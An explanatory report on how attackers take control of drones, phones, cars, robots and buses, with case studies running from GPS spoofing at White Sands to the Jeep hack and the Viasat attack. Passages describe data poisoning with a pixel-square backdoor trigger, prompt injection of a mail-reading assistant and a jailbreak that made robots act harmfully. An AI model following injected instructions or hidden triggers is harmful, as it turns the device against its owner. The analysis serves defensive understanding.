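# How adversaries take control of military and personal devices, and how relying on AI changes the risk

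## What it takes to control someone else's device

Hijacking a device means making it act for the attacker instead of its owner. For example, an attacker might take over someone's drone in flight and land it where they choose. Phones, cars, cameras, drones and the networks armies use to direct their weapons are all vulnerable to some degree, because they are computers that take in signals, run software and accept updates from outside. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, wrote in 2018 that the automation and connectivity behind modern American military power also make weapons more vulnerable to cyberattack.

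Artificial intelligence (AI) adds new weaknesses to devices. Many now rely on a trained model, a program that has learned from examples how to recognise objects, steer or follow written requests. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) attribute these weaknesses to the models' statistical, data-based nature. An opponent who can influence the data can influence the result without exploiting a flaw in the code.

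Interfering with a device is much easier than hijacking it. A smartphone and a small camera drone of the kind Russian troops have converted for the war in Ukraine show why.

### The parts an opponent can reach

The drone's command link, the radio connection to its pilot, is made up of several links. *Cybersecurity Best Practices for Operating Commercial Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UASs)*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists data links for control, telemetry (the drone's reports on its own state), payload, video and audio, and recommends encrypting them. Encryption keeps an eavesdropper from reading a link, but it does little against jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. When a transmitter near the front line jams the pilot's channel, for example, the drone stops responding.

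Jamming works by lowering the ratio S / (I + N), where S is the power of the wanted signal at the receiver, I the power of interfering signals and N the background noise. Below some threshold, the receiver can no longer decode anything. The survey *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026) attributes the loss of control to the jammer raising I. Since radio signals weaken with distance, a modest transmitter close to the drone can overpower a distant pilot's stronger one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, calls the control link a "tether" and finds that most unmanned systems fall or drift off course once it breaks.

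A phone's radio listens all the time. A modem chip, the baseband, processes each message from the cell tower and passes the results to the operating system. According to *ARIstoteles* (2026), a study of iPhones running iOS 12 to 14, baseband chips lack common protections, and almost no public security research had examined the program that receives their output, beyond its handling of text messages. An exploit is a technique or program that uses a software flaw to gain access or control, such as a malformed message that makes the modem run the sender's code. A zero-click attack needs no action by the user, so such a message would work even while the phone was in its owner's pocket.

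Both devices also find their position by satellite. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. For example, a transmitter on the ground can imitate a GPS satellite and make a drone miscalculate its position. Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) explains that a receiver will accept false signals if they are stronger than the real ones. A skilled attacker can sometimes use the error to steer the drone. The survey also lists radar, laser rangefinders and cameras as vulnerable sensors.

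Firmware is the code that operates a device's hardware, beneath the software the user sees. An adversary who rewrites a drone's firmware can take complete control of the drone, according to the same survey. This usually requires either an exploit or access to the machine. If a drone does not check the maker's digital signature, or has an unsecured port for technicians, someone at a maintenance depot or launch site can load altered code. Flaws in a phone's lower layers often give an attacker less than complete control. In *BaseMirror*, Li and Wen (2024) built a tool that recovered 873 undocumented commands for the modems in Samsung phones. From these commands they derived eight previously unknown flaws and confirmed them on a Galaxy A53, where the attacks cut off cellular service or gave access to files.

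A flaw is more valuable to an attacker when the system is mass-produced. If every copy has the same flaw, called a shared weakness, one attack works on all of them. For example, *CVE-2026-78306* in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public register of software flaws, covers sixteen models from the Chinese drone maker DJI. An attacker can use the flaw to disrupt control, video and telemetry in flight. The fix is a firmware update from DJI.

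The update channel that delivers fixes is therefore also a target. A supply-chain attack is tampering with a product, component, update or model before or as it reaches its user. If an intruder alters an update on a phone maker's server, every phone that installs it also installs the intruder's code. In July 2025 hackers carried out part of such an attack on "1001", Russian firmware for converting consumer drones to military use. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that they breached the servers that distribute it, put false messages on operators' terminals and then disabled the system. By March of that year the firmware was running on almost 200,000 Russian drones, according to SC Media's *Cyberattack compromises Russian war drone firmware developer*. The developers, who had an interest in reassuring users, said that the attackers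 had not altered the firmware itself. They still advised operators to disconnect their terminals, which shows that doubt about an update channel can itself do damage.

Unlike the rest of the software, the trained model follows rules that nobody wrote line by line. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute to eleven kinds of attack, separates the environment in which a model trains from the one in which it operates. In operation, the danger is the adversarial example, an input altered so that a trained model misreads it. For example, a few marks on a stop sign can make a car's software take it for a speed-limit sign. In training, the danger is data poisoning, planting material in the training data to change how the model behaves. An opponent might, for instance, slip mislabelled pictures of armoured vehicles into a public collection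 that a drone maker uses. Poisoning can also leave a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues describe a small square of white pixels that makes a model return the attacker's chosen label. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that developers keep retraining a model on data from its daily use, so misleading scenes that drones record in operation may shape the next version.

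Attackers can also exploit AI models that follow written instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material a model reads so that the model follows them. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools or a machine body, such as a phone assistant that reads its owner's mail and books flights. When that assistant reads a hotel's web page, the page might contain a hidden request to forward the owner's mail. The attack works because the model receives the owner's request and the attacker's text joined together.

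An attacker can also target the people who operate a device. CSIS estimates that a single small strike drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander who decides on the strike. An attacker can try to deceive any of them or weaken their procedures. The false messages on the "1001" terminals, for example, went straight to the operators. A phone has only its owner to deceive, and an attacker whose message persuades the owner to hand over a passcode does not need to find an exploit.

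### Five results of an attack

Specialists commonly sort the harm from an attack into three types: loss of availability (the system stops working), of confidentiality (secrets get out) and of integrity (the system does something wrong). *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) applies these types to weapons, with examples ranging from stalled supply software to a targeting model that mistakes friendly forces for hostile ones. Integrity is too broad a category for studying control, because it includes both a drone that is wrong about its position but still trying to carry out its owner's orders and a drone flying a course the attacker chose. Dividing integrity into three gives five possible results of an attack.

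| Result | On the drone | On the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Jamming cuts the link and the drone comes down | The phone loses cellular service |
| Watched | An eavesdropper sees the video feed | An intruder copies files or listens in |
| Fed false information | The drone miscalculates its position | The map or an incoming message misleads the owner |
| Steered | The drone flies where the attacker wants | The phone sends messages or runs programs for the attacker |
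| Turned on its owner | The drone strikes its own side | The phone approves a transfer out of its owner's account |

Only the last two, steering a device and turning it on its owner, count as hijacking, and most attacks stop short of them. The DJI flaw lets an attacker disable a drone, the "1001" intruders disabled a system and spread false messages, and the eight Samsung flaws cut service or exposed files. Hijacking is less common because it requires more. Noise is enough to disable a drone, and watching requires access to data but no control of the device. To steer a device, the attacker must predict how it will respond to each input and keep the owner from noticing or taking it back. Turning it on its owner also requires that the device be able to do harm and that the attacker get past any safeguards that protect the owner.

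The less dramatic results can still be serious, partly because they can last. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, notes that an adversary may alter an industrial process for long-term benefit while the process still appears to run as expected. A manipulated weapon can also harm its owner without hitting its own side. In a June letter about autonomous weapons, the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents, because the United States could lose access to bases or airspace abroad as a result.

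### Three degrees of delegation

How far an attack gets also depends on how much the owner lets the machine do on its own. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons, provides the most widely used definitions. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year, so the 2023 wording may be out of date.

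At the lowest degree of autonomy, a person approves each action. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not enemy tanks in general. At the next degree, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The directive calls these weapons operator-supervised, and their operators can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. At the highest degree, no person can intervene in time, either because nobody is watching or because events move too fast. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these degrees to the popular phrases human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. The same distinctions apply to a phone assistant, which may ask before every purchase, show its purchases as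 it makes them, or shop while its owner sleeps.

A weapon's degree of autonomy depends on how people use it as well as how it is built. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as one that a person supervises, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each strike, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. An opponent can also change the degree of autonomy by jamming the supervisor's link to the weapon, because the supervisor can then no longer stop it. If a weapon cannot carry out its commander's intentions, the Pentagon's directive requires it to break off the attack or ask the operator, and a weapon without a link can only break off.

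Last-mile autonomy, meaning software that guides a weapon through its final approach to a target a person chose, falls between the degrees of autonomy. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the targets on their screens, and the drones could correct their course even after losing the pilot's signal. Such software makes jamming less effective in the last seconds, but it also means nobody can call the weapon off. Sources disagree on whether anyone has reached the highest degree with a modern attack drone. Just Security cites reports that Russia's V2U can find, select and strike targets with no operator, while CSIS says that no one has yet fielded full autonomy of that kind and that Russia has come closest.

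CSIS also argues that the definitions focus on the wrong thing, because the software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones may make the lethal decision. Ukraine's battlefield system Delta draws on drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. An opponent could try to insert false information into any of these sources, and one success might mislead many units at once.

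### What each kind of evidence can show

A demonstration proves that something is possible. Li and Wen showed that the flaws they found work on one model of phone, but not how many attackers could find and use them. Wartime and criminal cases can show that someone has actually done it, but only if the account is accurate, and the parties often disagree. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking without a data link to an operator. Some analysts interpreted this as full autonomy, which the manufacturer disputes.

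Official tests come closer to giving a rate, because they show how often the tested systems fail. Between 2012 and 2017, US military testers found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the major weapons under development, according to Lawfare's *Summary* of the GAO report. GAO also found that programme officials dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. Each such objection needs checking, because a tester may start with access that an enemy would first have to gain.

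A controlled experiment changes one thing, in the attack or the defence, and measures the difference. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If an assistant follows 2 of 100 hidden instructions, the rate is 2 percent. Even a low rate may be too high if an attacker can try repeatedly to compromise a device. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 2 percent rate, 100 attempts give the attacker about an 87 percent chance. The rate also depends on whether the attack is adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. For example, a tester who knows that a filter removes suspicious sentences may keep rewording one until it passes. A defence may score well only because it was tested against older, fixed attacks.

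Formal verification can sometimes give a guarantee instead of a rate. It is mathematical proof that software meets a stated specification, for example that the program handling a drone's camera can never alter its flight commands. The proof covers only what the specification states, so verified flight software will still follow a false satellite signal if the specification assumes the receiver's readings are true.

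## Researchers' demonstrations on real drones, cars and robots

Since 2012, security researchers have several times taken control of real machines and published how they did it. They used false satellite signals, an unprotected Wi-Fi link, a car's mobile connection and the online services that manufacturers use to run their products. Their accounts show how hijacking works step by step, and how much an attacker needs besides the flaw.

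### Capturing a drone with false satellite signals

In December 2011 Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone almost intact. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had jammed the control link and then spoofed the GPS receiver, so that the drone landed in the wrong place. Todd Humphreys, who ran the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, doubted this, because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) examined the narrower question of how hard it is to capture a drone that navigates by civilian GPS.

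A GPS receiver calculates its position from timing. Each satellite broadcasts a known code, and the receiver shifts its own copy of the code until the two line up. The size of the shift gives the signal's travel time, and multiplying that by the speed of light c gives a distance. For satellite i the measured distance is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position and b the error in the receiver's clock. Four satellites give four equations, enough to solve for b and the three coordinates of x. Light travels about 3 metres in 10 nanoseconds, so a tiny change in the timing of the codes moves the calculated position.

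The Texas transmitter broadcast imitation codes that matched the real ones to within a few metres at the drone's antenna. At first the imitations were too weak to have any effect. The operator then raised their power above that of the real codes, and the receiver began to track them instead. The operator could then shift the timing gradually, so that the calculated position drifted without a sudden jump that would give the attack away. The drone also had a standard check that discards any satellite whose signal disagrees with the others. In written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, Humphreys explained that this check didn't help because the false signals all agreed with one another.

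What happens next depends on the autopilot. Suppose a drone has orders to hover at 18 metres and measures its height by GPS alone. The autopilot compares the measured height ĥ with the ordered height h₀ and sets the vertical speed to

v = −K(ĥ − h₀)

With K = 0.5 per second, a reading of 20 metres makes the drone descend at 1 metre per second. If a gust had really lifted the drone to 20 metres, the reading would fall as the drone came down, and the descent would slow and end at 18 metres. A false signal breaks this loop because the reading depends on the transmitter instead of the drone's position. If the attacker holds the false height at 20 metres, the autopilot, working as designed, keeps the drone descending until it hits the ground after 18 seconds.

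Steering is harder than crashing for the same reason. To stop this drone at 10 metres, the attacker must know when its true height is 10 metres and lower the false height to 18 metres at that moment.

The Texas team tried this on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), published by the lab's own research centre, WNCG, the Department of Homeland Security agreed to the test if the team brought all the equipment, including the drone it meant to attack. The team chose a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone about five feet long, of a type police use. It hovered about 60 feet above a sandy basin, 620 metres from a transmitter on a hilltop. The false signals captured the receiver at once and made it appear that the drone was climbing, so the drone came straight down. A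 safety pilot took over at about 10 feet.

Accounts from the same lab differ on how the field test ended, though the team had captured the drone's GPS receiver either way. The summary of a later paper, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014), describes navigation errors that made the drone crash, while Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* reports that the operator at White Sands saved it.

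The Hornet Mini was better protected than the drone in the example above because it measured height with a pressure altimeter and ignored GPS height. However, its software used GPS vertical speed to predict height between altimeter readings, so the false climb still affected its height estimate. In *Using One Part of GPS, Ignoring Another*, a letter to the trade magazine GPS World, the navigation specialist James Farrell objected that this meant conditions were not fully normal. The designer of the drone's navigation software had said that an operator could turn off the vertical-speed input from the control station and that the drone "would still fly fine".

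Shepard and colleagues had flown the drone as sold, though, and attackers will usually encounter devices in their default settings. Even with that one input turned off, the drone would have depended on GPS for its horizontal position. Farrell's objection shows that this descent was easy to prevent, but not that the drone was safe from spoofing.

The researchers reported important limits. They demonstrated the attack at 620 metres. Humphreys estimated a range of several tens of kilometres, because the transmitter only needs to receive signals from nearly all the satellites the target can see, but the White Sands test did not check this. For a smooth capture and fine control, the attacker must know the target's position to within a few metres and its speed to within a few metres per second. Humphreys told Congress that this implies tracking the drone by radar or laser. The team achieved short-term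 control in three dimensions across the White Sands test and a rehearsal in the university's football stadium. Kerns and colleagues used analysis and simulation to explore how an attacker might lead a drone far from its flight plan without raising an alarm, but their field test showed only "rudimentary control".

Michael Toscano, head of the drone industry's American trade association, drew attention to those limits at the same hearing. He said spoofing was feasible against a low, hovering aircraft with minimal safeguards but much harder in real conditions, and that the Texas team had needed four years to write its software. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), an earlier trade report, had also described the result as the takeover of an unprotected drone in ideal conditions.

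Humphreys testified that building such a transmitter was beyond the average hacker, but estimated that more than 100 university researchers could do it with a year of work. The two sides differed mainly on how long the difficulty would last. Humphreys also noted that much cruder equipment could confuse a drone's navigation if the attacker did not care about being noticed.

Later work supports a view between the two. In 2013 the Texas lab tested the technique on a private yacht, partly to learn how easily the bridge instruments could reveal the attack, according to UT Austin (2013). In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) tested popular DJI and Autel drones in a closed chamber. They built a signal generator that an operator could steer live with a joystick. The drones were still vulnerable, but an attacker had to adjust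 the false signal carefully in real time to take full control, as expected when the control loop is broken.

Civilian drones have gained little protection since. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) finds that signals carrying proof of their origin remain largely unavailable to civilian operators. It also mentions that GPS spoofing disrupted the missions of US border-patrol drones. Both sides in the war in Ukraine now routinely spoof drones.

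### Taking the pilot's place

Taking over the pilot's link lets an attacker steer a drone directly, whereas spoofing GPS requires guessing how the autopilot will react. In December 2013 the security researcher Samy Kamkar published the design for SkyJack, a drone that hijacks other drones. It targeted Parrot AR.Drones, small quadcopters that owners flew over Wi-Fi from a phone or tablet.

The AR.Drone's link had no encryption and no authentication, so it did not check who was sending commands. Its only protection was that it refused a second pilot while the first was connected. SkyJack got around this by forcing the owner's device off the connection and joining in its place. The attacker could then fly the drone and watch its camera. According to Kamkar, the attacker could also command several captured drones at once.

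SkyJack needed no exploit, because the drone worked as designed and could not distinguish one pilot from another. Every AR.Drone of that design within Wi-Fi range was therefore vulnerable. Fixing this meant changing the link so that the drone could recognise its owner. The attack reveals little about the security of drones that already do this. The Texas researchers wrote in Scientific American that existing secure protocols should keep impostors off a command link, although an attacker can still jam it.

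### From a car's entertainment unit to its brakes

Cars raise a different problem, because the part an outsider can reach usually doesn't control the vehicle's movement. In 2010 researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego sent messages over a car's internal network that stopped the engine and affected the brakes. Critics replied that an attacker with physical access to the network could just as easily cut a cable. The same groups broke into a car remotely the following year, but did not identify the model or explain their methods in detail. Manufacturers continued to play down the threat. After Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of parts of a Ford and a Toyota through a physical connection, Toyota said that it focused on stopping wireless attacks from outside the vehicle and that its systems were "robust and secure".

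Miller, then at Twitter, and Valasek, of the security firm IOActive, set out to do the same from a distance. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes their attack on a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. The vehicle came straight from a dealer, according to a US government notice, IC3's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*.

The researchers got in through Uconnect, the unit behind the dashboard screen that runs the radio, navigation and mobile data. One of its internal services accepted requests from the mobile network without authentication. Sprint's phone network let devices contact each other, so any Sprint device in the United States could reach the car. Valasek tested this from Pittsburgh on the Jeep in St. Louis. Through the open service, the researchers could run their own code on the unit's main chip, which let them read the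 car's location, change the picture on the screen, turn up the volume and disable the radio's knobs.

Controlling the radio's main chip was not enough to reach the brakes or steering, because only a second chip in the unit could send messages on the networks that connect the car's control computers. But the main chip could load new firmware onto the second one, which did not check for the maker's digital signature. After several weeks of studying the firmware, the researchers wrote a version that passed on their messages.

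Cars of this kind use a shared network called a CAN bus. Every computer on it receives every message, but the messages carry no proof of which computer sent them. A computer that receives a well-formed instruction to turn the wheel therefore cannot directly check whether it came from the parking assistant or the radio.

Even so, the researchers had only partial control. They could work the indicators and door locks with ordinary messages, but stopping the engine or disabling the brakes took diagnostic messages, which mechanics use. Most of the car's computers ignore diagnostic messages when the car is moving faster than roughly 5 to 10 miles per hour. At low speed, the researchers could trigger a workshop procedure that left the driver without brakes. When they imitated the Jeep's collision-prevention system and ordered the car to brake, the brake computer also received contradictory messages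 from the real system, and it switched collision prevention off instead of braking. The Toyota they had attacked earlier had followed whichever message arrived more often. To turn the Jeep's steering wheel, they first had to silence the real parking assistant with a diagnostic message, so this too worked only at low speed.

The remote access was real, but the paper's account of braking and steering is narrower than the press coverage. Fortune (2015), citing a report in Wired, described hackers breaking into a Jeep on the highway from miles away, with software that could send commands to its steering, brakes and transmission.

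The Jeep also shows how automation gives an attacker more to control. Forged messages could turn the steering wheel only because the car had a self-parking feature. Valasek and Miller believed such features made driving safer, but they also called them an opportunity for an attacker.

To estimate how many vehicles shared the weakness, Valasek and Miller scanned the mobile network for cars that answered. They found 2,695 in one session, with only 21 repeats. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. If one catch contains n₁ animals, a second contains n₂ and m appear in both, the population is about n₁n₂/m, so few repeats mean a large population. Adapting this method, they estimated that between 292,000 and 471,000 vehicles from the 2013 to 2015 model years were vulnerable, including Ram trucks and Dodge Durangos. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million. The scan could find only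 vehicles that were connected at the time, which may be one reason the estimate was low. The researchers did not break into the cars they found, so they could not be certain that all of them were vulnerable. They also noted that a malicious program could spread from car to car with no action by any driver, but they did not build one.

The researchers told Fiat Chrysler about the open service in October 2014 and about the mobile-network route in May 2015. Fiat Chrysler released a patch on 16 July, five days before Wired's article. On 24 July Sprint blocked the traffic that the attack used, and Fiat Chrysler announced a recall. The CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) records it as a safety recall agreed with the federal road-safety regulator. Sprint's block protected cars without any action by their owners, but not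 against an attacker within close range. The patch, which made cars refuse incoming connections, protected only the cars that received it.

### Robots, buses and vacuum cleaners

More recent demonstrations involve devices that stay connected to their maker or to nearby phones. In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids, all made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw was in the Bluetooth function that owners use to connect a new robot to Wi-Fi. The robots shared the same built-in encryption keys, so a key taken from one worked on the rest. An attacker within Bluetooth range could run programs with full privileges, and an infected robot could attack others nearby. Miller and Valasek had warned that an attack could spread between cars in the same way.

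Makris and Finisterre did not publish a count of robots at risk from the Bluetooth flaw. Earlier in 2025, they had found that Unitree's older Go1 shipped with a remote-access service that buyers had not been told about. The service's records listed about 1,900 robots, and Unitree closed it. The researchers said Unitree had stopped answering them before they published the Bluetooth flaw. Unitree later announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them.

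A robot that takes spoken or written requests can also be hijacked through its AI model. This requires no flaw in the robot's radio, so patching the Bluetooth function would not prevent it. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on such robots, cites an experiment in which researchers jailbroke a Unitree Go2 and a wheeled Jackal robot. They worded requests to get past the model's safety rules and made the robots carry out harmful actions.

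In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo region, tested what the makers of its electric buses could do to them remotely. It put a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL in a tunnel inside a mountain, cut off from outside signals. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and run diagnostics, and that this access extended to the battery and power-supply controls. It concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter did not find that anyone could drive the bus remotely, and the bus's cameras were not connected to the internet. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air.

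Hundreds of Yutong buses run in Norway, so a maker with this kind of access could affect many at once. Ruter found a maintenance channel but no sign that Yutong had misused it. Yutong said that it follows the law wherever its vehicles operate, stores the data in Germany and uses it only for maintenance and improvement. This reply was more about data than control. The danger depends on who can use the channel, including anyone who breaks into Yutong's systems or can compel the company to act. Ruter planned to set stricter security requirements for future purchases and to build barriers that would let it cut its buses off from outside control.

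In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to about 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners in 24 countries through DJI's servers. Azdoufal wanted to drive a newly bought DJI Romo with a game controller, and used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with the servers. They checked that Azdoufal was a genuine customer but not which robots that customer owned. Azdoufal could therefore see through the vacuums' cameras, listen through their microphones, view maps of their owners' homes and steer them. DJI said it had already found the flaw in an internal review in late January, and fixed it with two updates in February that required nothing from owners.

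One faulty permission check on a server exposed the vacuums, so an attacker could reach them without being nearby or using special radio equipment. The Texas team, by contrast, had to build a transmitter and bring it within range of a single drone. AI can now do much of the work of understanding an unfamiliar protocol, so similar projects probably take less time today than the four years of software development that Toscano cited in 2012.

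### What selected successes can prove

These results come from a small sample, which is biased because researchers look for targets they expect to break. Valasek and Miller compared the designs of many vehicles in 2014 and chose the Jeep because it fitted their budget and was one of three that combined many ways in, a simple internal network and plenty of computer-controlled features. They warned that their choice did not show that other makers' cars were more secure. It also does not show that the average car was as weak as the Jeep.

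Published demonstrations also don't show how often attempts fail. Suppose 50 teams each study a different model of car for a year, and five find a remote route to the brakes. Those five will probably publish, and most of the other 45 will not, because a failed attempt makes a weak paper or conference talk. Readers would see the same five papers if only five teams had tried and all had succeeded, so they cannot tell from the papers whether the failure rate was 90 percent or zero.

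Accounts of successful attacks sometimes mention failures. Miller broke the Jeep's entertainment unit several times while working on the hack and took the car back to the dealer, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely*. The researchers' paper also describes forged braking messages that the Jeep rejected. These details give some idea of the effort involved, but they come only from teams that eventually succeeded.

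Unpublished successes bias the record in the opposite direction, making attackers look less capable than they are. A government or criminal group with a working attack has a strong reason to keep it secret, because publishing it could lead to a patch. Public demonstrations therefore cannot show the most that attackers can do or how often they fail. More papers of the same kind would not fill either gap. Filling them would require testing devices chosen without regard to how weak they look and reporting every result.

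The bias matters less when many devices share a weakness. One successful attack on a Jeep is good evidence that other cars with the same software are vulnerable, however the researchers chose the Jeep. Valasek and Miller's scan and the recall confirmed that the weakness was widespread, and Azdoufal likewise got responses from 7,000 vacuums.

Demonstrations also differ in how long their results hold. The Jeep attack stopped working over the mobile network once Sprint blocked the traffic, and DJI fixed its vulnerability within weeks, so these results describe the products only as they were at the time. The Texas result has lasted longer because it relies on the design of civilian GPS, which drone makers can't patch, although they can add other sensors and checks. Sathaye and colleagues could still capture consumer drones ten years later.

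Test conditions can make an attack easier or harder than a real one. The Texas team knew exactly where its target was, and the target was not moving. An enemy would have to find and track a drone that might be moving fast. But the team also had to avoid harming anyone and kept a safety pilot ready, and an attacker who only wants the drone to crash can skip the most difficult part of the work. Valasek and Miller spent months with their own Jeep, but any attacker who can afford the same model can do that too.

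## Cases from war

Devices attacked in war weren't chosen for being easy to study, and their owners fight back, so these cases show which methods people use in practice and how quickly the other side adapts. They seldom establish why a particular device failed, because one side usually has the wreckage, the other has the control records, and both have reasons to give a slanted account. Reliable failure rates are as rare as they are for published demonstrations.

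### Video from Predator drones

In 2008 the US military discovered that insurgents in Iraq were watching live video from its drones. Its Predators, used for surveillance and strikes, sent some of their video without encryption. *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009) reported that Iranian-backed Shiite fighters had captured the video with $26 commercial software.

The fighters could apparently watch the drones' video but do nothing more. A senior defence official said there was no evidence that they had jammed the drones' signals or taken control, according to HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*. There is little doubt that they intercepted the video, because the Americans found days' worth of recordings on militants' laptops, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*.

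The military was slow to fix a weakness it knew about. De Luce (2009) reported that senior officers had dismissed the risk in 2004. In 2009 a defence official told journalists that the military had already dealt with it. But according to Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* (2019), an investigation using public sources, the military probably did not finish encrypting its whole fleet of Predators and their larger successors, Reapers, until 2014.

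### Iran's capture of the RQ-170

Iran claims to have gone much further in December 2011, when it captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a CIA stealth surveillance drone, near Kashmar, about 140 miles inside the country. Early news reports said Iran had shot the drone down. Iran then showed it almost whole on television and said its specialists had taken control of it.

The unnamed Iranian engineer whose account Humphreys doubted gave the most detailed version. The engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that the jamming forced the Sentinel onto autopilot and that false GPS signals then made it land as if it had reached its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said Iran picked a landing site at almost the same altitude as the base, but the remaining difference of a few metres damaged the drone's underside, which is why banners hid it on television.

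American officials said operators had lost control of the drone because of a malfunction. One told Fox News that the hijacking claim was "ludicrous".

In The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, US specialists said Iran would first have had to find the RQ-170, a stealth drone, at perhaps 40,000 feet. Dennis Gormley of the University of Pittsburgh thought this was beyond Iran's air defences. Iran would then have had to jam an encrypted GPS signal for a long time and replace it with a false one that the drone's receiver would accept. American aeronautical engineers added that the RQ-170 navigates mainly with an inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's motion with onboard sensors and needs no outside signal.

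These objections have possible answers, but none has been proven. An aviation website pointed out that Iran had recently acquired a Russian system that might have detected the drone's transmissions, so Iran may not have needed radar to find it. James Lewis of CSIS suggested that Iran, with Russian help, might have found a flaw in how the encryption worked with the drone's control systems. False GPS signals can also mislead an inertial navigation system if the aircraft uses GPS to correct it, as many do.

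The physical evidence fits both accounts. Iran argued that a malfunctioning drone would have suffered more damage. Several specialists replied that the hidden landing gear suggested a rough landing, but the engineer's story also includes one. The specialists also said that a drone that had only lost its link would have flown back to Afghanistan, so if the American account is right, something else must also have gone wrong.

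Retired general Harry Raduege argued that a country with such a capability would not reveal it. His objection is weakened by the fact that Iran did not announce the details. Reporters got them from a source who did not at first know that the newspaper would publish them.

Logs from the drone's navigation computer, which Iran holds, or the records of its control station, which the United States holds, might settle the question, but neither country has published them. Most of the specialists thought a malfunction was more likely. That is reasonable given how much Iran would have had to get right, but the judgement is based on plausibility.

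A later Iranian claim was easier to check. In February 2019 a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the Guards had taken control of seven or eight US drones over Syria and Iraq, and Iranian media published drone footage in support. Bellingcat used the on-screen coordinates to match the scenes to satellite images of the area around Haditha in Iraq, and dated the footage to between June 2016 and August 2017. The footage seemed genuine and showed a drone, probably a US Army Gray Eagle, making a forced landing and then being destroyed on the ground by an explosion.

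Nothing in the footage showed that Iran controlled the drone. Bellingcat noted that, with control, Iran could have crashed it much harder or tried to fly it to Iranian territory. Bellingcat could not tell whether Iran had intercepted the video, broken into a command centre as it claimed, or obtained the recording from someone else.

### Viasat's modems

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack cut off tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and the rest of Europe from KA-SAT, a satellite internet network belonging to the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) gives a timeline and a cause, which is more than is available for most wartime cases.

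At about 03:02 UTC, a flood of traffic from modems or attached equipment in Ukraine began to push other customers' modems off the network. Technicians forced the offending modems offline, but others took their place. From about 04:15, large numbers of modems across much of Europe disconnected over roughly 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect.

The attackers had entered through a wrongly configured VPN appliance, a gateway that lets staff reach an internal network from outside. From there they moved to the part of the network that technicians used to manage customers' modems, and sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory. The satellite was unharmed. Anyone who controlled this management channel could reach thousands of devices at once. Ruter identified the same danger in the maintenance access to its Chinese-made buses.

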